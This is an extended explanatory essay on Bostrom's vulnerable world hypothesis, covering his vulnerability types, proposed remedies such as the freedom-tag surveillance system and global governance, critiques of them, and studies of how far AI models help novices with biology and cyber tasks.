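Szilard could not easily have kept this secret. Many of his colleagues would have kept publishing unless he told them why they should stop, and telling them would have spread the idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, people might have accepted a ban on glass, but old pieces would have remained for years. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with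 abandoned cities, no electricity, police raids on private homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. The survivors' descendants face the same danger once they relearn how to make glass.

The story shows that humanity's safety in the 1940s depended partly on a fact of physics that nobody had chosen. It is not evidence that an easy weapon of some other kind is possible.

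### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is today's world order, and it has three features:

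- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have the usual wide range of human motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual".

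Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people in 2019), a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression.

Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thought that even someone who deeply distrusts government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

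Bostrom regarded the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", though he thought it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not mean that civilization is doomed, since people might change the world order in time or find a defence.

The hypothesis is also difficult to refute, because it sets no date and "sufficiently" covers whatever changes turn out to be enough. If ordinary licensing of laboratories prevented every disaster, a believer could say that the world had moved far enough from the default condition. Bostrom makes a stronger claim in his informal version, that survival would require "historically unprecedented" policing, global governance or both.

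### Four ways to be vulnerable

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. In the standard case, the easy bomb, each bomb ruins one city, but one person in a million would have been about 7,700 people in 2019, and they would not need to cooperate or even know of each other. The technology can be harder to use if each use does more harm. Bostrom thought most cities would probably escape if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bulky bomb of a few kilotons. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thought civilization would probably last only a few years.

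In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles in submarines so that they could retaliate after any attack. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would have come through fairly well, and fear of being attacked first could have started a war that neither side wanted. Gubrud expected something similar from nanotechnology. Bostrom added in a note that a race to build superintelligence could take the same form.

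In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is catastrophic even if no single actor is powerful. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which ordinary industry and transport would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

Type 0 covers accidents. A physics experiment might start a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Bostrom counted an accident as Type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with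 perfect coordination. If they took the risk because they feared a rival, he classed it as Type 2a.

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), proposed a fifth type of vulnerability that needs no black ball. Harmless inventions accumulate and come to depend on one another, until the failure of a few could bring down the rest. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals may now need satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If a system has fifty essential parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut one pigment factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had relied on it. Companies also spend too little on resilience, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, even if its failure harms many others.

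Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes practically certain. This goes well beyond his evidence, since a shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the end of civilization, and he concedes that engineers have deliberately made computer networks robust. But he found a gap in the urn model, which gives each invention its own colour even though the danger may lie in a combination of inventions. Better policing would not prevent this kind of collapse, because nobody intends it.

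### Why not stop inventing?

Bostrom rejected a general halt to technological development. He counted scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a halt would mean stopping almost all invention. He thought this was unrealistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom preferred the differential technological development he had recommended in 2002. He thought researchers should avoid laser methods of enriching uranium, for example, because these could make bombs easier to build while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper. They should also be wary of speeding up DNA synthesis machines, but should speed up better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, the order matters, because a defence could come before the weapon it defends against. To scientists who say that somebody else would do the work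 anyway, Bostrom replied that if their efforts made no difference to the date of a discovery, they would be wasting their time.

This policy works only if people can guess a ball's colour before they draw it. Bostrom therefore amended the metaphor, giving the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that experts draw up a "tech tree" showing which inventions lead to which, and mark the dangerous branches in advance. He compared these experts to a good car mechanic, who can find a fault because he knows how the parts fit together. The comparison somewhat overstates what the experts could know, since mechanics work on cars that already exist. A reliable map of dangerous technologies would also be very useful to the apocalyptic residual.

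Delay is also not enough if destruction stays easier than defence however far technology advances. People would then need some other protection for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

### Halving the number of destroyers

Another remedy is to change what people want. For Type-1 vulnerabilities Bostrom thought this nearly hopeless, because some technologies might need only one willing user anywhere in the world. He estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The reasoning can be reconstructed as follows:

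1. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might be about a thousand if each could kill a million people, or one if each could kill billions.
2. Bostrom therefore spread the possibilities evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which a requirement of 1 to 10 attackers is as likely as one of 10 to 100.
3. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the number required lies between the residual's new size and its old one.
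4. On a logarithmic scale that gap always has the same width, log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30 of one order of magnitude.
5. If the possibilities cover six orders of magnitude, the chance of landing in the gap is 0.30/6, or 5%. If they cover three, it is 0.30/3, or 10%.

Bostrom wrote only "several orders of magnitude", but a range of three to six reproduces his figures. Removing 90% of the residual would, by the same method, reduce the risk by only about 17% to 33%.

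Bostrom's method treats the residual as either large enough to destroy civilization or too small, and doesn't account for how long an attack might take. If one success is enough and the residual has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, halving it cuts the yearly chance to about 5%. Civilization's chance of lasting twenty years then rises from 12% to 35%. This gain would be valuable if a defence were twenty years away, but halving the residual would make almost no difference over several centuries. Changing motives is therefore a better way to gain time than Bostrom's estimate suggests.

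Ćirković complained that Bostrom had said little about who these people are. He argued that the group is not fixed and that the useful question is which experiences lead someone to become one of them. His answer was that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He called this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He feared a vicious circle in which growing surveillance creates more of the people it is meant to catch.

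A novel is weak evidence for this. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, formed in a democracy, and Ted Kaczynski developed his views in one. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to increases in the residual, so if surveillance doubled it, the long-run risk would rise only a little. Still, Ćirković is right that the residual's size is not fixed, and anyone who proposes surveillance as a remedy should ask how it would change that size.

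Motives matter more when only a few governments have the dangerous technology. Bostrom noted that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. He was pessimistic again about Type-2b vulnerabilities, guessing that half of humanity might take part in something ruinous to save less than 1% of a year's income. If people became altruistic enough to refuse anything less than 2%, this would help only when the gain on offer fell between the two figures.

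Bostrom also regarded secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment as partial remedies. Nobody can restrict materials as common as glass, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. The remaining options were stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrated the policing with the "freedom tag".

### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

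Robin Hanson read an early version of the paper and replied in November 2018 in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He acknowledged that Bostrom did not claim the world was vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and Hanson had "yet to see anyone show a data series" with such a trend. He also worried that unlikely but extreme cases are a poor guide to policy, because other equally extreme cases may point towards less government.

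In support, Hanson pointed to a 2012 claim by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have two thousand years ago. He also pointed to Sandberg's plot of an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The military historian Trevor Dupuy had developed the index from work such as *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the American army. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

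Sandberg gave these results in a tweet, and there is little to check them against. A writer at the Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, said he had never seen an analysis comparing lethality with cost. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

The figures that suggest growing vulnerability are no better. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, but that power belonged to states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a growing "harm radius", in which one person could hurt perhaps five others with a rock, a hundred with a bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. But no one could have inflicted the nuclear harm alone, because building the weapon took the whole Manhattan Project.

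Aum Shinrikyo is a better test, because it had money and wanted to end the world. Its 1995 attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023). The apocalyptic residual therefore exists, but even an organised part of it fell short of Bostrom's threshold by a factor of tens of millions. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), Jebari and Adler think that terrorism is unlikely to threaten human extinction and that war between great powers is the larger danger. Bostrom's threshold is much lower than extinction, but their argument is still a reason to worry more about Type 2a than Type 1.

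The missing trend is good evidence against a steadily growing danger but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive without warning. A chart of the largest bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. The long run of safe draws is still some evidence against his hypothesis. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, so survivorship bias alone does not explain its absence from history.

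### What AI lets an individual do

Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI helps people without training, which is closer to what Hanson asked for. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core steps, against 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. The AI group did tend to get further through the procedures, and a later pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

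AI made far more difference on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the gap was only partly due to laboratory work needing practical skill that nobody can learn from text. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, of whom 12 succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.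 But only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The trial's reassuring result is therefore out of date, though only a new trial could show how much better novices would now do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But killing a million people would take far more than completing a laboratory exercise. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, stresses that such tests fall far short of estimating the real danger.

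Anthropic reported in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This is the company's own account, but it can see what people try to do with its models. If it is right, Kelly's claim about lone individuals is becoming harder to extend from killing to other kinds of harm. To meet Bostrom's threshold, though, hackers would have to halve the world economy for a decade. Manheim's argument is relevant here because so many servers and companies run the same software that one flaw could affect them all at once.

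The people Anthropic blocked from possible weapons work in biology were scientists, not novices, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Bostrom expected that only specialists like these would at first be able to use some black balls, perhaps for several years, and he thought closer screening of laboratory staff could reduce the risk during that time. How long such a period lasts now depends partly on how quickly AI models become able to give novices correct advice.

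## Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

Screening laboratory staff protects civilization only while a dangerous technology is hard to use. Once almost anyone can use it, the police have to find every attacker before the attack. Bostrom called the lack of such policing and the lack of reliable global governance "governance gaps", and he considered a remedy for each.

Preventive policing is a state's capacity to detect and stop gravely illegal acts before they happen. It would have to work almost perfectly, even against people who can't be deterred by punishment. Global governance would have to be just as reliable with states, even when they had strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

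| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: mass destruction becomes easy | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| Type 2a: powerful actors gain by attacking | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type 2b: many small harms add up | Needed only if harm is hard to see or reverse | Needed if some states let others bear the cost |
| Type 0: accidents | No direct help | Helps only once someone has noticed the danger |

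If the climate were much more sensitive, a government could fine polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped punishment. Bostrom thought closer surveillance might be necessary if an invention made it much easier for organised crime to expand, or if a mob grew by killing everyone who refused to join it.

Better policing at home could make war between states more likely or more destructive. The bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties, but Bostrom thought it at least as plausible that the overall effect would be bad.

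### From recording to arrest

Bostrom illustrated an intensive form of preventive policing with a short description of a society he called the "High-tech Panopticon". It works as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones face several directions and continuously upload encrypted video and sound.
2. Software interprets the recording as it arrives, using the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
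3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People could take the tag off only in places with other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. Machines and people would check the officers for abuse, but Bostrom did not give wearers the view into the control room that Brin wanted. Like Brin's wasp-sized cameras, the tags would defeat encryption by filming people as they type.

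Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how widely a government could apply such a system. He also mentioned milder versions, in which glasses could replace the necklace or only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear a tag.

### The price

Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person for a year cost about US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, or about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). His claim seems to hold only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. World GDP was then roughly $135 trillion, and the share was about 0.8%.

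Purchasing-power parity is a reasonable way to value the officers' wages, but countries buy cameras and computer chips at world prices. The difference matters little, because $140 was a hypothetical price and Bostrom expected costs to keep falling. He also thought the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would save money on police, courts and prisons.

At the average cost of $140 per person, surveillance would take 28% of output in a country that produces $500 per person each year. A system that must cover everyone would therefore need rich countries to pay for surveillance in poor ones, and the rich countries would probably want some control over it.

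### A thousand false alarms for every plotter

Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million would be 8,000 such people. If a system flagged all of them but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each person correctly flagged.

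Bostrom guessed that after easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even with the required error rate of one in ten thousand, about 800,000 innocent people would go to prison. He also imagined that a frightened state without universal monitoring might imprison anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. Among people with exactly a 1% chance, there would be ninety-nine innocent people for each plotter. A milder policy would only bar such people from obtaining the necessary materials.

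These figures count each innocent person once, but a freedom tag would monitor its wearer continuously. If the tags wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, there would be 8 million false alarms daily. Over a year, that would be 365,000 false alarms for every true one, assuming each plotter set off one alarm. To keep the yearly ratio at a hundred to one, the daily error rate would have to be about one in 3.65 million.

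The harm to an innocent person who is flagged depends on how the police respond. If an officer needs ten minutes to dismiss an alarm, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle 8 million alarms a day. A world that can afford universal tags could also afford those officers, and most of the people flagged would suffer no more than an annoying conversation. The number of alarms becomes worrying if the police treat each one as grounds for arrest.

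In a footnote, Bostrom suggested sending each suspicious recording, without names, to a hundred random citizens. The authorities would see it only if at least ten voted to investigate. If each citizen had an independent 5% chance of wrongly voting to investigate, the vote would remove about 97% of false alarms. If the chance were 10%, it would remove fewer than half. The safeguard would therefore work badly for anyone whose religion or hobbies made many people slightly nervous. With 8 million alarms a day, everyone on Earth would also have to judge a recording about every ten days.

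The system must also miss almost nobody. If it caught 99.9% of the 8,000 plotters, eight would still succeed. If each destroyed a city, the total damage would fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but if each could kill billions, a single success would exceed it. To keep the chance of missing anyone to one in ten, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 80,000. Engineers can reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but that produces more false alarms. They would also have no past examples of an attack with a newly invented weapon.

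Something close to Bostrom's frightened state already exists in Xinjiang, in western China. Police there have used a computer platform that combines data from checkpoints, phones and cameras to pick out people for questioning or detention. It has flagged people for reasons such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The authorities detained very large numbers of people who had planned no violence, more because of what they had decided to count as suspicious than because the software was faulty.

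### What machines can now watch

When Bostrom wrote, software could recognise faces and transcribe clear speech, but it was poor at working out what someone in a video was trying to do. Since about 2023, general-purpose AI models have been able to describe long recordings and answer questions about them, which is most of what the tag's second step requires.

Automated monitoring has also become fairly cheap. At 2025 list prices, one of Google's least expensive models could process a day of low-resolution video and sound, at one frame per second, for roughly a dollar or two. That is several hundred dollars a year, already within a factor of about five of Bostrom's $140. A real system could cost less if simpler software discarded the hours when someone is asleep or sitting at a desk. But the devices, data connections and officers would add to the cost, and one frame per second could miss a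 quick movement of the hands.

Reliability has been harder to achieve. Around the 2024 Olympics, France tested camera software designed to detect a few kinds of event, such as fires, people on the ground and abandoned bags. Official evaluators found that it was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but unreliable with bags and fires. The software was simpler than the newest AI models, so these results probably understate what is now possible. However, preparation for an unknown kind of attack is much harder to define than an abandoned bag.

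No country has made everyone wear a monitored camera, and the European Union has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places. But people have begun to buy glasses that film and pendants that record and summarise their conversations. Bostrom had thought convenience might gradually bring society to the point where full surveillance needed only "one more turn of the screw".

### Building it before anyone needs it

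Bostrom thought that if governments waited for a black ball to appear before building such a system, they might not have enough time. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments could have only days or hours to respond, but a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build.

Bostrom expected international agreements to be slower still. Countries have to understand a problem, negotiate and set up institutions, and one may change its mind while another is being persuaded. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible, yet the superpowers spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament. He admitted that countries had dealt successfully with the thinning of the ozone layer.

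Events since then partly support both sides. In early 2020 governments confined billions of people to their homes within weeks of recognising a pandemic, so they can find the will to act quickly. Apple and Google released a contact-tracing system in only about two months, but in most countries too few people used it for it to contain the disease. Even two months would be too long if the threat were a weapon that anyone could copy from a blog.

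Bostrom's compromise was to develop the surveillance in advance but hardly use it. He recognised that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete system of control that a later ruler would only have to switch on. He quoted Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police turned on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would tempt anyone who later wanted to abuse them.

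To reduce this danger, he suggested "structured transparency", which limits what each person can learn from the system and requires several independent bodies to approve its operation. Suppose five bodies each hold part of a digital key, and any three can unlock the recordings. If each has an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that three or more become corrupt is under 1%. But if one president appoints the heads of all five, the bodies may become corrupt together, and the chance could rise to about 10%.

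Cryptography can also let the police learn one fact without seeing everything else. If they want to know which phones were near all three of a set of crime scenes, existing methods can compare encrypted lists of the phones near each scene and reveal only the numbers that appear on every list. This works because the police can state their question exactly. A freedom tag has to look for any sign of a dangerous plan, so its software must examine everything. Anyone who can change the software's definition of "suspicious" can therefore change what the system is used for.

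Bostrom thought a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, because it could replace a worse one that a government would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. This is reasonable if such a crisis is likely, but if it never comes, the careful project has only added a danger. He also noted that even a well-run system might lead other governments to copy it without the safeguards.

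### A government above the police forces

If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one country with weak policing would endanger everyone. Even a well-governed country might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy. Bostrom compared such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Some Type-1 dangers would therefore require both preventive policing and global governance, and a nation that voted against the freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device, might have to accept it anyway.

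Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which striking first was safe, and wrote that effective global governance would make the solution "trivial". The global institution would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and would inspect them as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. But the solution is trivial only because he defined effective global governance as the ability to solve such problems. The hard part is persuading nuclear powers to give up their weapons while they fear one another, and the Baruch plan failed at this step in 1946.

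Bostrom's argument supports giving the institution only the power to prevent disasters such as great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst damage to shared resources. The institution would not need to be legitimate. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, he wrote, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in a dire emergency.

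He was describing what would be sufficient to prevent devastation, not saying that the world should have such a superpower. The remark also leaves out how a country could reach that position without provoking the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

### A reason without a verdict

Bostrom concluded that the possibility of a black ball gives people "a pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but can be outweighed. He thought the strength of this reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In the paper, he did not judge whether these changes would be desirable all things considered.

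He listed several objections to them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down unpopular beliefs, and make people cautious and dull. He also repeated his 2005 warning that if a single world authority goes bad, all of civilization does. He discussed these objections only briefly because, he said, they were already well known, and he warned readers not to conclude that he thought them weak.

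He suggested starting with much narrower measures, such as screening laboratory staff, tracking dangerous materials and equipment better, and protecting whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed their own synthesis machine. But he added that such measures might protect only temporarily, and that anyone able to influence policing or global governance as a whole should consider that fundamental changes "may be the only way" to give civilization general protection.

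Some readers wrongly took the freedom tag for a plan, but Bostrom's paper is not neutral on surveillance. A reader who accepts its argument should become more favourable to surveillance. How much more should also depend on whether the remedies it discusses would work, and the likely rates of false alarms and missed plotters are some reason for a smaller change.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

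In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) doubted that the benefits of Bostrom's remedy outweighed its harms and suspected there were other solutions. But he wanted to go beyond "reflexive dismissal", and asked whether someone could design a surveillance system that detected catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He called this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he meant very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, since nobody can prove mathematically how a police force will behave.

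Nielsen had two grounds for hope. First, he thought companies like Apple had done surprisingly little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. Second, the people who built past surveillance systems mostly wanted to protect a regime. They rarely faced competition, allowed outside oversight or divided the work among bodies with different motives, so he thought even obvious improvements remained untried.

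His proposal was partly a response to researchers who hope to build provably safe AI. Safety proofs help only if the builders want safe AI, whereas good surveillance might also catch builders who do not. He thought surveillance suited this task because it is more naturally a monopoly than computing is.

That last point fits poorly with his example of Apple, which has to keep customers who could buy another phone and, as Nielsen acknowledged, has no power of life and death over them. A surveillance monopoly that worked with the police would lack both restraints. The best reply is that it could still have competing auditors, much as a state has one army but several courts, newspapers and parties that scrutinise it. Nielsen left the design for later, so his proposal remains a research programme.

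### Who speaks for humanity?

Scholars of international security worried more about the authority to declare an emergency than about cameras. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that would put the survival of humankind first. Sears thought the usual aim, national security, could make threats to humanity worse. This is a problem for preventive policing, because the agencies most able to run it exist to protect one nation from the others. Bostrom could reply that he shared the worry, since he expected stronger domestic control to do little for peace and relied on global governance instead.

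Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry thought that Sears had kept too much of the old way of thinking. Their 2023 paper, *Existential security*, starts from a theory that treats "security" as a political move. A leader declares that something precious faces destruction, and if the audience agrees, the leader may take measures that would normally be unacceptable.

Hobson and Corry saw two dangers in making this move on behalf of humanity. First, it may have no natural limit. A threat such as an approaching army is definite and eventually passes, but a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm, and there are always more of those. Second, somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states might pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Hobson and Corry noted that people have often justified violence by appealing to humanity and civilization. They regarded Bostrom's paper as the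 most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead.

Ćirković answered that they had misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only in proportion to the threat, and that something like the Panopticon may be necessary if humanity is unlucky. Bostrom had also limited his case to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This is a fair defence of what Bostrom wrote about using the system, but it is less convincing about building it, because his argument from timing requires governments to start before they can see how large the threat is. The remark about a dominant superpower also supports Hobson and Corry, since it is a good example of one country's interests being treated as everyone's.

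### If the system worked as planned

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) granted that the surveillance would be run by good people, extremely effective, democratically agreed and worldwide, but still found serious drawbacks. She argued that people form new ideas more freely when nobody is watching, so constant recording would discourage unusual thoughts and unusual lives. Trust between friends might also mean less if a machine guaranteed everyone's good behaviour.

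The best reply is that these losses are small beside the death of 15% of humanity, and that a system on standby would avoid many of them. That reply holds only if a black ball is fairly likely and the surveillance would stop it. Brewer then dropped her assumptions one at a time. Without good people in charge, the system could entrench a tyranny, and anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek a job inside it. If it were less effective than people believed, they might neglect other defences. If some countries stayed out, attackers could operate from them. She also doubted that people would vote for it, since each would give up a great deal for a small gain in personal safety.

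Bostrom had accepted several of these points, and he wanted global governance because of the danger from countries that stay out. But global governance makes the problem of bad rulers worse, because it leaves fewer places beyond their reach. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, went further and argued that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. He thought fast and broad technological progress could reduce the danger instead.

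Tabarrok's conclusion can be correct even if the surveillance prevents every attack, because humanity could recover from many of the disasters Bostrom wanted to prevent, but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose there is a 20% chance of devastation this century without surveillance, and one such disaster in ten would ruin humanity's future for good. The existential risk is then 2%. Surveillance that prevented all of these disasters but had a 5% chance of creating a permanent tyranny would save an enormous number of lives on average, while more than doubling the existential risk. If the chance of tyranny were 1%, or if the weapons would leave no survivors, surveillance would reduce the existential risk.

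## Economists against a single world authority

More than a decade before Bostrom described the freedom tag, the economist Bryan Caplan tried to estimate the chance that a tyranny would take over the whole world and last. He did so in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan had mentioned in a post on the economics site Econlib (2005) that the two editors had asked him to contribute to the book, which was written mostly by natural scientists.

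Caplan, Robin Hanson and the law professors Ilya Somin and Craig Lerner have all argued against a single world authority, and all four teach at George Mason University. The university's economists are well known for distrusting government, so agreement among these four is less striking than it would be elsewhere. But they gave different reasons, several of which do not depend on libertarian politics.

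### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan used "totalitarian" only for governments that try to remake human nature. People resist being remade, so such governments rely on terror, and by the estimates he used they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Ordinary dictatorships, which have smaller ambitions, often last a long time. Caplan asked whether it was luck that the main totalitarian regimes did not.

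He thought it mostly was. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war that Hitler chose and his generals were less keen on. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes softened only under their successors: Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for themselves, and Gorbachev's modest reforms went further than he intended. Caplan argued that these systems had not proved unworkable, since they were most secure while they were starving millions of people. The reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

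Caplan's main explanation was that the new leaders could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and notice this. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and Albania did, but it would then stop learning from abroad and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better country to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought stagnation might help the government, since forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

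North Korea's later history does not fit this account very well. The ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, despite the example of a far richer South Korea next door, and it now has nuclear weapons to deter anyone from removing it. If foreign examples are a weaker check than Caplan believed, people already have less protection than he thought, so a world government would take away less than he feared.

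### Technology and the party's secret sceptics

Caplan did not think better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the greater danger to such a regime came from officials who privately doubt it and may one day lead it. He therefore worried more about brain scans and genetic tests that could keep doubters out of the party, drugs that could make people docile, and treatments that could stop a dictator from ageing. He thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had been good enough.

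On this view, the freedom tag would be less useful to a tyrant than its critics assume. But Caplan may have made the distinction too sharp, because a device that recorded officials' private conversations would surely expose some of the doubters.

He also considered how a totalitarian government would handle other catastrophes. Its subjects are afraid to report bad news, which helps to explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But when brute force can solve a problem, such a government can move very fast, as Stalin's did in building an atomic bomb. A totalitarian world state might therefore be bad at recognising dangers, but quite good at fighting the ones it did recognise.

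### What's your p?

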